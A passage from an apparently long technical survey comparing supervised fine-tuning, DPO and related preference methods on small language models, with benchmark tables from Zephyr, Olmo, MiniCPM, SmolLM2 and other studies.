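|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback only | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen answers | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
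| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |

The model trained with DPO but without SFT performed very poorly. It solved the riddle about a race and then printed empty role markers, so it evidently had some relevant ability but hadn't learned the chat template.

This may be because DPO's loss puts very little pressure on the model to learn anything that good and bad answers share. Both answers in a pair follow the same template and finish with the same end-of-turn marker. If training made that marker much more likely in both, the two changes would cancel in the gap and the loss would stay the same. SFT does put pressure on the model to learn these shared features. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the end marker alone accounted for more than four fifths of the SFT loss.

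A base model also makes a poor reference model. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the preference pairs resemble what the reference model would write, but a base model that hasn't been trained to answer requests would hardly write such answers. When no SFT checkpoint is available, they recommend first training a model on the chosen answers and using it as the reference.

In the last row of the table, adding DPO after SFT raises the MT-Bench score by 0.36 but the AlpacaEval win rate by only 0.42 points, which is well inside the margin of error. Tunstall and colleagues describe this as a large increase on both tests, but the AlpacaEval result doesn't support that. A win rate above 85% leaves little room for improvement, so the test may have been too easy to show a difference.

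The finished Zephyr model had three epochs of DPO instead of one and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval. Its lead of nearly 5 points over the SFT model on AlpacaEval is about three times the standard error of the difference, so the longer training probably helped. It's less clear how much the gain would matter to users, because GPT-4 both scored the training answers and judged the tests. The researchers also used MT-Bench to compare different numbers of epochs, which may have slightly inflated the 7.34.

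After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign that it has memorised the data and training should stop. The second and third epochs still raised its scores. But when the SFT stage had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse, so the best length for one stage depends on the length of the other.

### When imitating the better answers does harm

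In the Zephyr table, SFT on the chosen answers lowered both scores, while DPO on pairs containing the same answers raised them. *Olmo 3* reports a clearer case of this, from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. Its developers took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. They then used the data in two ways, starting from the same SFT checkpoint:

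| Olmo 3 7B (development version) | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| DPO, chosen over rejected | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on the chosen answers lowered all ten scores. Those answers were fairly good, since Qwen3 32B, which wrote them, averages 83.2 on these tests. The developers suggest that the answers were still weaker than the examples the model had already learned from, so imitating them made it worse.

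DPO raised the average through large gains in mathematics and code, but IFEval fell by 4.5 points, slightly more than it did with extra SFT. The developers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, and a gentler round of SFT might have done less damage. Even so, settings alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 8 points between DPO and extra SFT on the same answers.

The cancellation that stops DPO from teaching the chat template probably helps here. SFT trains the model to copy everything in an answer, including its mistakes and habits. In DPO, habits that appear in both answers largely cancel out, so the model learns mainly from how the answers differ.

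### The contrast between two mediocre answers

If that explanation is right, DPO should be able to improve a model using answers worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this first with something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B produced 5.9 on average before the extra training:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
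|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the example, as expected. DPO pushed it in the direction from 2 headings to 3, and kept going far beyond anything in the training data until nearly every word was a heading. The model produced 81 headings, which no user wants. The result shows how DPO can improve on its training answers and how it can also exaggerate any harmless-looking difference between them.

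The same approach also works for general quality, though the effect is smaller. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama 3.2 3B's average over eight tests from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 63.9 to 56.1 with SFT and rose slightly, to 64.5, with DPO.

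They then tried to replace the expensive preference data behind Tülu 3 8B. Its developers had used models with 70 billion parameters or more among those that wrote the answers, and GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000 for the scoring. Geng and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 3B for every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for every rejected one, with no judge at all:

| Tülu 3 8B | Average of 11 tests | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
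|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 57.2 | 71.3 | 12.2 | 76.0 |
| DPO on the original pairs | 63.0 | 80.4 | 32.8 | 84.2 |
| DPO on Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.1 | 83.4 |

The pairs labelled by model size, with the larger model's answer marked as better, did about as well overall. The larger model's answer was not always better, but GPT-4o agreed with the label 80.5% of the time, and DPO evidently still works when a fair number of labels are wrong.

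A simplified model shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. Suppose that perfect behaviour is a direction in space, and that a model's ability is the cosine of the angle between its own direction and the perfect one. Let the student have a cosine of 0.6 and the two teachers 0.3 and 0.1. Imitating either teacher would probably make the student worse. But subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's gives a step with a component of $0.3-0.1=0.2$ along the perfect direction. The step also contains the teachers' errors, but in a space with very many dimensions these are almost always nearly at right angles to the student's own, so a moderate amount of training improves the student overall. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, though a language model is far more complicated.

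The quality of the answers still matters. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen models of seven sizes in all 21 combinations, results improved as the quality gap between the two answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the student worse than before DPO. Both answers in those pairs were better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training, so the student may have been learning to avoid good answers.

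Olmo 3's developers ran into a similar problem with their ordinary chat model. They updated the UltraFeedback procedure with a better judge and better models, but training on the new pairs gave an average of 55.4 over nine tests, against 55.5 with their old pairs. They suspected that the new models were all too good to provide a useful contrast. Ensuring that the candidates included weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. (Zephyr's developers had deliberately avoided always rejecting the worst answer, although they report no comparison.) Adding pairs of answers from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised the average to 60.4.

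Larger models tend to write longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, so DPO trains a model to write longer answers as well as better ones. In a fifth of the pairs scored by GPT, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. To reduce this effect, the developers limited the difference to 100 tokens for chat requests. This lowered some mathematics scores, but in informal trials they almost always preferred the shorter answers.

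Later work extends these findings to reasoning problems. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) confirms that pairs from weak models remain useful for training models that reason at length. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the chosen answers fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. For students with 7 to 72 billion parameters, wrong answers from smaller models worked better than the student's own, in both code and mathematics. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 59.7% of programming problems when the rejected answers came from a model of its own size, and 63.3% when they came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

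Cai and colleagues suggest that a strong model's wrong answers are often nearly right. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list. A rejected answer that returns the smallest number differs from the correct one on the point that matters. A rejected answer that fails only when every number is negative is mostly right, so training the model against it also makes correct code less likely. But the quality of the rejected answers alone doesn't explain the results. Rejected answers with their words shuffled, attached to the wrong problems, still worked better than gibberish of the same length, so at least part of the benefit must come from something cruder than comparing two solutions.

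### Which preference dataset to use

A developer with an SFT checkpoint and no wish to generate pairs can download them. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran DPO with the same settings on five public datasets, then built a sixth, UltraMix, from parts of the others. The table gives averages over 14 tests for three small models:

| Pairs used for DPO | OLMo 2 7B | SmolLM2 1.7B | OLMo 2 1B |
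|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 45.04 | 34.04 | 33.29 |
| TuluDPO | 48.27 | 35.31 | 37.63 |
| UltraFeedback | 47.26 | 35.13 | 36.56 |
| ORPO mix | 47.08 | 34.05 | 35.68 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 46.51 | 32.63 | 35.30 |
| HelpSteer | 45.78 | 33.66 | 34.99 |
| UltraMix | 50.02 | 36.57 | 38.74 |

TuluDPO, the preference dataset made for Tülu 3, worked best of the original five for all three models. All the datasets helped both OLMo models, but two of them made SmolLM2 worse and a third made no difference to it. TuluDPO is also several times the size of UltraFeedback, so it gives a model more training as well as different examples.

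These averages are weak evidence of chat quality. The 14 tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and instruction following, but only IFEval tests the last of these, and none uses a judge model or human rater. On IFEval, the effect of a dataset depended on the model. UltraFeedback raised Qwen 2.5 7B from 68.1 to 75.7 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B slightly, from 72.5 to 71.6, although both had been through the same SFT. TuluDPO raised Qwen by 10 points and Llama by 8.

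Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels by scoring every answer with a separate reward model. Its scores matched the given order in only 70% to 80% of pairs in the four general datasets. Some of the mismatched pairs are probably labelled the wrong way round, but not all, because reward models make mistakes too.

UltraMix keeps well-written requests for which the reward model agrees with the label. It has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, which supplied about four fifths of them. The first version lagged on IFEval and code, so the researchers added pairs for mathematics, code and instruction following until the scores improved. UltraMix's lead on these tests is therefore somewhat less convincing, even though it holds for models that were not used to design the dataset.

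One of their experiments seems to contradict the work on contrast. On a newer dataset, HelpSteer3, keeping only the pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher raised the average by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only the pairs with a large difference in reward lowered it by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. But the second filter kept only about the top 40% of pairs, so the drop could come from having less data. A very large difference may also add nothing, which would agree with the levelling-off that Geng and colleagues found.

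### Other ways to train on preferences

DPO has many rivals, which differ mainly in the data they need and in what keeps the model from drifting:

| Method | How it differs from DPO |
|---|---|
| PPO | Scores newly written answers with a reward model |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) | Also scores new answers, but compares each with others written for the same request |
| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Needs no reference model, and divides each answer's log-probability by its length |
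| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) | Uses single answers marked good or bad, with no need for pairs |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) | Adds a penalty for the rejected answer to the ordinary SFT loss, with no reference model |

ORPO is the only one of these designed to merge SFT and preference training into a single stage. (The ORPO mix in the dataset comparison is named after it, but Djuhera and colleagues used it for DPO.)

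Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared all six methods on three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained on versions of UltraFeedback with LoRA, the method that leaves the original weights fixed. These are the MT-Bench scores, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge:

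| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

The first row, which Sinha and colleagues label "Base", shows the public chat versions of these models. Their developers had already given them extensive chat training, so they had less left to gain than Zephyr's SFT checkpoint. No method except ORPO changed any model's score by more than 0.3 points, and with only 80 conversations in the test, much of that change could be noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which method works best straight after SFT, but it suggests that another round of training on UltraFeedback is unlikely to improve a finished chat model much.

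ORPO's collapse on Llama is far too large to be noise, and the model's scores fell in all eight MT-Bench categories. The SFT part of ORPO's loss may have contributed, since it trains the model to imitate UltraFeedback's chosen answers, and Geng and colleagues found that imitating the weaker ones harmed this same Llama model. But that harm was a few points out of 100, whereas ORPO cut the MT-Bench score by two thirds, so an unsuitable learning rate or another fault in the setup seems a more likely cause. ORPO did no unusual damage to SmolLM3, and it did better than DPO in Feuer and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B.

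Sinha and colleagues also tested how easily a simple classifier could tell chosen answers from rejected ones using the models' internal activity. KTO made the two easiest to separate, and DPO made them harder to separate in Llama and Qwen. But DPO scored slightly higher than KTO on MT-Bench for both models, so clearer internal separation did not make the answers better.

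## The same models before and after each training stage

Few developers publish a small model's scores at every stage of its training. The Allen Institute for AI has done so for several models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, and some other developers give scores after SFT and again after DPO. Where a base score is available, most of the gain in instruction following came from SFT. DPO raised the judge's score of almost every model, but its effect on IFEval ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 17. Most of the losses on other tests were small, but OLMo 7B's arithmetic score fell by almost two thirds during DPO.

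### Scores at base, SFT and DPO

Each cell below lists the base, SFT and DPO scores in that order, with a dash for a missing score. The brackets give the version of the test, which for GSM8K means the number of worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | IFEval | Judge model's score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 20.5 → 26.1 → 24.2 (loose) | – → 41.5 → 50.9 (AlpacaEval 1.0) | 7.0 → 12.5 → 12.5 (8) |
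| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 19.6 → 39.7 → 37.9 (loose) | – → 70.9 → 83.5 (AlpacaEval 1.0) | 32.5 → 25.0 → 9.0 (8) |
| OLMoE (September 2024) | 16.6 → 43.3 → 48.1 (loose) | – → 69.2 → 84.0 (AlpacaEval 1.0) | 3.0 → 40.5 → 45.5 (8) |
| OLMoE (January 2025) | – → 56.6 → 65.6 (prompt-level, loose) | – → 5.8 → 19.5 (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | – → 55.7 → 64.6 (8) |
| OLMo 2 1B | – → 50.5 → 67.1 (prompt-level, loose) | – → 2.4 → 9.5 (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | – → 52.1 → 59.0 (8) |
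| OLMo 2 7B | – → 66.9 → 73.0 (prompt-level, loose) | – → 10.2 → 27.9 (AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled) | – → 74.6 → 82.6 (8) |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | – → 57.1 → 56.7 (average) | – → 6.11 → 6.13 (MT-Bench) | 31.1 → 47.5 → 48.8 (5) |
| MiniCPM 2.4B | – | – → 6.89 → 7.25 (MT-Bench) | – → 53.8 → 53.4 (UltraEval software) |
| Stable LM 2 1.6B | – | – → – → 5.42 (MT-Bench) | 17.4 → – → 34.8 (5) |

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the same tests on the first three models, so those rows are comparable. The next three share the Tülu 3 test setup. Otherwise, it is safer to compare scores within a row than between rows. The two OLMoE models have 6.9 billion parameters and use 1.3 billion for each token. Stable LM 2's final scores also reflect a short training stage after DPO that taught the model who made it and what its limits were.

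### What SFT contributed

SFT raised the IFEval score by 27 points for the September OLMoE, 20 for OLMo 7B and 6 for OLMo 1B. DPO then raised OLMoE's score by another 5 points and lowered each OLMo model's score by about 2. Those two drops are within the margin of error for a test of 541 prompts.

OLMo 1B's small gain and low score probably reflect its training more than its size. OLMo 2 1B, from the same institute and about as large, scored 50.5 on IFEval after SFT and 67.1 after DPO. The two models' scores come from slightly different test setups, but that difference changed OLMoE's IFEval score by only 2 or 3 points, so it can't explain the gap. OLMo 2 had better pre-training data and about 866,000 SFT examples, drawn mainly from the Tülu 3 mixture.

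The effect of SFT on arithmetic scores depends even more on the data. OLMoE's GSM8K score rose from 3.0 to 40.5, which Muennighoff and colleagues attribute to the mathematics they added to its SFT set. About a sixth of the set's 608,000 examples came from MetaMathQA, a dataset derived from the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. The score of OLMo 7B, which was tuned on an earlier mix with less mathematics, fell from 32.5 to 25.0.

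Stable LM 2 is a similar case. MetaMathQA made up nearly half of its 827,000 SFT examples, and its GSM8K score doubled over the whole of chat training. Its scores on common sense and science questions barely changed, with ARC-Challenge staying at 43.3 and HellaSwag and WinoGrande each falling by about a point. TruthfulQA rose from 36.8 to 45.6. There are no separate scores for the SFT checkpoint, so it isn't clear how much of these changes came from DPO.

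SFT had a much smaller effect on knowledge in the larger models. MMLU rose by 1.6 points for OLMoE and 3.4 for OLMo 7B. OLMo 1B gained 11 points, but it started at 25.0, the score expected from guessing among four options. It may have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions as much as new facts.

### Instruction data that comes before SFT

Bilibili's experiment showed that instruction data late in pre-training can raise a base model's scores. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM tested whether the advantage lasts through SFT. They took one unfinished 2.4-billion-parameter model, completed its pre-training in two ways, and gave both versions the same SFT afterwards. One version finished on ordinary pre-training data. The other had SFT examples and other high-quality text mixed in:

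| MiniCPM 2.4B, after SFT | Ordinary finish | Finish with SFT data and high-quality text |
|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (exams in Chinese) | 40.0 | 52.6 |
| MMLU | 44.6 | 50.9 |
| GSM8K | 27.7 | 42.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 27.7 | 30.4 |

Doubling the SFT stage of the 1.2-billion-parameter MiniCPM from 6 billion to 12 billion tokens changed each of seven scores by less than a point. Mixing SFT examples and other high-quality text into late pre-training instead raised C-Eval by 8 points and MMLU by about 2, but lowered GSM8K by 2. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of data, so either could be responsible for the gains.

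OLMo 2 and the January OLMoE finished pre-training on a mix with about 17% instruction data and about 20% mathematics. In a trial on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 before any chat training, adding instruction data and forum questions and answers to a mix of web text raised the score on 200 GSM8K problems from 28.5 to 46.0. The high GSM8K scores of these models after SFT are therefore partly due to late pre-training. The January OLMoE scored 13 points higher than the September one after SFT, but it is hard to say why because both its late pre-training and its SFT data had changed.

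### What DPO added

On AlpacaEval 1.0, where a judge compares answers, DPO raised the win rate by 9 points for OLMo 1B, 13 for OLMo 7B and 15 for OLMoE. Only OLMoE also improved on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers meet given constraints.

The newer models improved on both. OLMoE is the most useful comparison because the institute put nearly the same architecture through two recipes and ran both versions on the same tests. In September 2024 its DPO data consisted of 60,800 pairs from UltraFeedback. The January version followed the Tülu 3 recipe, with new SFT data and better-chosen pairs:

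| Change from SFT to DPO | September 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (prompt-level, loose) | +4.1 | +9.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | +1.1 | +13.7 |
| GSM8K | +4.9 | +8.9 |
| Average of 12 tests | +0.1 | +2.7 |

The preference pairs are probably a large part of the reason, though the checkpoints going into DPO also differed. For OLMo 2, which used much the same method, the developers collected answers to about 367,000 requests from a pool of 20 models and from early SFT versions of OLMo 2. GPT-4o then rated each answer on the same four criteria as UltraFeedback. Including OLMo 2's own answers should help by keeping the pairs close to what it would write.

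DPO also raised IFEval scores more when the SFT checkpoint was weaker. OLMo 2 1B gained 17 points, reaching 67.1, which is about what the 7-billion-parameter version scored before DPO (66.9). The larger model gained 6 points. Muennighoff and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned two checkpoints of OLMoE, one from before the last 100 billion tokens of pre-training and one from after. The earlier checkpoint scored 39.7 after SFT and the later one 43.3, but after DPO they were nearly level, at 47.9 and 48.1.

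SmolLM2's scores hardly changed from the SFT model to the released one. MT-Bench rose by 0.02, MMLU-Pro by 0.2 and MATH by 1.4 points. Yet *SmolLM2* describes UltraFeedback as the most consistently effective of several preference datasets, with improvements on all three benchmarks. The dataset alone can't explain the small gains, since UltraFeedback also produced OLMoE's 15-point gain in win rate.

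The strength of the training may matter more. SmolLM2's developers kept the model close to its reference with a $\beta$ of 0.5, five times Zephyr's value and 50 times Stable LM 2's. MiniCPM's developers used a learning rate ten times SmolLM2's and trained on UltraFeedback plus some code and mathematics pairs of their own. Their model gained 0.36 on MT-Bench. Nobody has varied these settings one at a time on SmolLM2, so mild training is only a plausible explanation. SmolLM2's SFT data was also newer and more varied than that of most earlier models, which may have left less to gain from UltraFeedback.

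OLMoE probably didn't respond well to DPO because of its mixture-of-experts design, since the dense models in the OLMo 2 family, which use all their parameters for every token, gained just as much. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried chat training with an extra loss that spreads the work evenly among OLMoE's experts. This loss slightly lowered the average score after both SFT and DPO, but the score rose about 4 points from SFT to DPO with or without it.

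### OLMo 7B's lost arithmetic

Here are OLMo 7B's scores in more detail:

| Test | Worked examples in the prompt | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0 | – | 70.9 | 83.5 |
| MMLU | 0 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| HumanEval | 0 | 32.3 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| XSTest (safety) | 0 | 80.8 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 32.5 | 25.0 | 9.0 |
| BBH | 3 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 16.6 |

Taken at face value, the last two rows are among the worst cases of alignment tax in any small open model, although DPO would look like a large improvement from the win rate alone.

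Size is an unlikely cause. OLMo 1B is much smaller and apparently went through the same recipe, but DPO raised its BBH score from 27.2 to 30.6 and left its GSM8K score unchanged, though at only 12.5 that score had less room to fall. OLMo 2 7B is about the same size as OLMo 7B and gained 8 points on GSM8K.

A lack of mathematics in the SFT data could explain the first drop on GSM8K, from 32.5 to 25.0. It explains the second drop poorly, because BBH, which is mostly not mathematics, fell even further at that stage after barely changing during SFT.

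Chance doesn't explain OLMo 7B's 16-point fall either. Every GSM8K score in this comparison is a multiple of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. With that sample, the fall is more than four times the standard error of the difference. Chance could explain OLMoE's smaller changes, because the standard error of a single score near 40 is about 3.5 points. With DPO, OLMoE's score rose from 40.5 to 45.5 in the released version and fell from 43.0 to 36.0 in the version that skipped the end of pre-training. The released version's gain is probably real, though, because its score also rose in the later test setup, from 42.5 to 47.4.

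Another possibility is that the model could still solve the problems but no longer wrote its answers in the expected form. GSM8K and BBH are the two tests in the table that put worked examples in the prompt, and the software looks for an exact match with the right answer. A model that DPO has pushed towards long, conversational replies might ignore the examples' format and lose marks for correct answers. MMLU and HumanEval have no worked examples, and their scores fell by only 1.4 and 3.5 points. This explanation fits the pattern best, but it isn't certain, because another table in the same report lists BBH with no worked examples, and OLMo 1B's scores on the same tests did not collapse.

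The published figures may also contain a mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues give OLMo 7B an average of 49.1 over seven tests after DPO, but the seven scores they print average only 46.0. An average of 49.1 would require about 21 more points in total. A BBH score of 38 instead of 16.6 would supply them, as would a GSM8K score of about 30 instead of 9.0. The averages for the other OLMo checkpoints are also off, but by only 0.7, and OLMoE's are correct. Perhaps the developers reran some tests and didn't update every average, in which case the low scores could still be correct.

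Reading the model's answers to a few dozen GSM8K problems would show whether it got worse at arithmetic or only at presenting its results. Until somebody does that, OLMo 7B gives stronger support for using several kinds of test than for any estimate of the alignment tax.

### Smaller losses, and where they fall

MiniCPM's developers also report an alignment tax, though a mild one. DPO lowered the model's average score on 11 tests from 52.3 to 51.6. Scores fell most on two Chinese-language knowledge tests (by 2.5 and 2.7 points) and on HellaSwag (by 2.6). They fell by less than 0.7 points on each of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and BBH, and rose slightly on both code tests.

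The main preference set was UltraFeedback, which is in English, and the developers' own pairs covered code and mathematics. The model therefore lost most on Chinese, which made up little or none of the DPO data. Scores don't always fall in languages left out of chat training. Stable LM 2's developers used no multilingual data at that stage, and the model's scores rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points in all six European languages they tested besides English. But those figures cover SFT and DPO together, so a gain from SFT could have offset a loss from DPO.

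Safety scores fell more consistently than any others in the Allen Institute's models. In the Tülu 3 setup, which averages several safety tests, DPO lowered the September OLMoE from 65.8 to 51.4. The 12-test average barely changed, from 39.7 to 39.8, because gains on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval offset the loss. On XSTest, the only safety test in the original comparison, the score fell just 1.5 points. The January version scored far higher on safety after SFT, at 94.5, and lost only 3 points in DPO. OLMo 2 1B also lost about 3 points, and OLMo 2 7B about 1.

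Training for too long on preferences can do similar damage. Muennighoff and colleagues also tuned OLMoE with KTO and stopped at two points:

| OLMoE after KTO | 1.3 epochs | 2.6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 81.6 | 81.0 |
| XSTest | 86.6 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K | 45.5 | 41.0 |
| IFEval (loose) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| MMLU | 51.2 | 51.0 |

The XSTest score fell by 24 points, while the win rate and the IFEval score hardly changed. A second pair of runs, with a different optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), lost 22 points on the same test. At the shorter length, KTO matched DPO's average of 57.7, so the method itself isn't the cause. Developers who used AlpacaEval or IFEval to decide when to stop training would not have seen the drop.

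### What RLVR adds after DPO

The Allen Institute finished its newer models with RLVR on problems from GSM8K, MATH and a set of prompts with checkable constraints. Each cell below gives the change from DPO first and the further change from RLVR second:

| Test | OLMo 2 1B | OLMoE (January 2025) | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | +7.1, −0.4 | +13.7, −1.5 | +17.7, +1.2 |
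| IFEval (prompt-level, loose) | +16.6, +3.0 | +9.0, +0.8 | +6.1, −0.7 |
| GSM8K | +6.9, +9.3 | +8.9, +7.8 | +8.0, +2.5 |
| MATH | +0.9, +6.6 | −1.0, +1.0 | +5.0, +2.2 |
| BBH | +0.2, +2.0 | +0.1, +1.2 | +1.5, +0.3 |
| MMLU | +3.5, +0.1 | −0.4, +0.2 | −0.3, +0.5 |
| Safety | −3.3, −2.3 | −3.1, −1.0 | −0.9, −0.4 |
| Average of all tests | +3.7, +2.1 | +2.7, +0.5 | +4.5, +0.6 |

DPO produced almost all of the win rate. It also produced most of the gain in IFEval, even though RLVR trained the models on the kind of constraints IFEval tests. None of the further changes in IFEval is clearly larger than sampling error. Tülu 3 8B's scores on the two tests follow the same pattern.

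RLVR mainly improved arithmetic. GSM8K rose by 9 points for OLMo 2 1B, 8 for OLMoE and 2.5 for OLMo 2 7B. OLMo 2 7B had less room to improve, so the share of errors removed is a more useful comparison. RLVR removed 23% of the errors that OLMo 2 1B still made after DPO, 22% of OLMoE's and 14% of OLMo 2 7B's. However, these models had been trained on GSM8K's own training problems, and the gains on other reasoning were much smaller, with BBH rising by at most 2 points.

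Safety fell a little further in all three models. This kind of reward does not favour refusals, so a model could lose some of its caution without any penalty. Each fall after DPO is small enough that it might be noise, but all three are in the same direction.

An average gain of half a point is also hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. When tuning SFT for OLMo 2 7B, the developers recorded three runs with the same listed settings, and their average scores were 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97. This range of 0.4 points is close to the 0.6 points that RLVR added to the finished model. In another pair of runs, averaging the loss over tokens instead of summing it lowered the score by 1.5 points. The developers also applied RLVR to their best DPO checkpoint and tried several settings for it, which tends to bias the final score upward.

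The table can't show what RLVR would do without DPO, because it always came after DPO. A model that went straight from SFT to RLVR might gain more from RLVR, or it might need DPO first. Which skills each stage improves also depends on the problems that developers choose to reward, as the experiments with IFTrain showed.

Newer training recipes make it harder to separate the effects of each stage. Instella-MoE uses 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, and Liu and colleagues released checkpoints of it after SFT, after DPO and after the final stage. That final stage starts with reinforcement learning aimed at instruction following, then trains the model under the guidance of several teacher models. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the final one would therefore measure the combined effect of both methods.

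### Data aimed at one skill

Broad training recipes can leave models weak at particular skills, such as following the background instructions in a system prompt. In an example from Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), a system prompt tells an assistant to write sales emails and stay on that subject. When a user who can't cancel an Apple TV subscription asks it to write to Apple's chief executive for help, GPT-4o politely declines, while Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B writes the email.

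Real system prompts contain many such rules. Mu and colleagues collected prompts from two public collections of custom chatbots and found an average of 5.1 rules per prompt, counting only rules that an answer clearly keeps or breaks. They also wrote a stress test around a text adventure game, with between 1 and 20 simple if-then rules in the system prompt. The success rates of all five models they tested, including GPT-4o and two reasoning models, dropped close to zero as the number of rules grew. The test included no attempts to trick the models, and a short program checked the answers.

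A good IFEval score doesn't guarantee that a model will follow constraints in its system prompt. Mu and colleagues rewrote IFEval, moving the constraints into the system prompt and leaving only the basic task in the user's message. Models that could follow a constraint in one place didn't always follow it in the other, though specific training could help.

Mu and colleagues made that training data from 1,850 of the collected prompts. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules, then wrote some user messages that fitted them and some that conflicted with them. One example is a chatbot that plays a duck and may answer only in quacks and actions. A fitting message asks where to find food, and a conflicting one orders the duck to speak English. They prepared examples for both SFT and DPO.

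To measure the effect, they held back 14 system prompts and wrote 239 test conversations for them by hand. Another 504 conversations include examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, to distract the model. GPT-4o judges whether each answer follows the rules. This is a much narrower task than choosing the better of two answers, and its verdicts matched the researchers' own on 94% of 134 answers. Other tests in the study involve users who try to break the rules, for instance by tricking the model into revealing a secret code.

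Mu and colleagues report that training on realistic data improved performance considerably, but that no current method makes a model reliably follow its system prompt. The test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so a developer using a very different kind of system prompt may see smaller gains than those measured on the test prompts.

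## Models below one billion parameters

Chat training still improves language models with 100 to 500 million parameters, but there is little evidence for preference optimisation at that size. One study compares SFT and DPO on open-ended requests, but uses only 50 of them to measure helpfulness. Two others apply DPO mainly to questions with a fixed set of answers, a task very different from conversation. The highest win rates come from comparisons with base models without chat training, which are easy to beat.

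### OPT-350M on Anthropic's preference data

OPT-350M is a base model that Meta released in 2022. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) made three chat versions of it. The training data was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 160,000 pairs of replies in which people marked the more helpful or more harmless reply. The first version had two epochs of SFT on the chosen replies, the second had only DPO, and the third had SFT and then DPO. Pant was using the graphics cards available through Google Colab, so both DPO runs used LoRA and lasted one epoch.

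Each version then answered 50 ordinary requests and 50 that contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape", with a limit of 50 tokens per reply. A reward model scored the replies, and the scores usually fell between −10 and 3. Pant counted a reply to an ordinary request as helpful if it scored above −2, and a reply to a harmful request as harmless if it scored at least −3.

| OPT-350M | Helpful replies | Average score, ordinary requests | Harmless replies | Average score, harmful requests |
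|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 22% | −2.89 | 42% | −3.60 |
| SFT | 56% | −1.32 | 48% | −3.52 |
| DPO | 46% | −2.35 | 36% | −3.58 |
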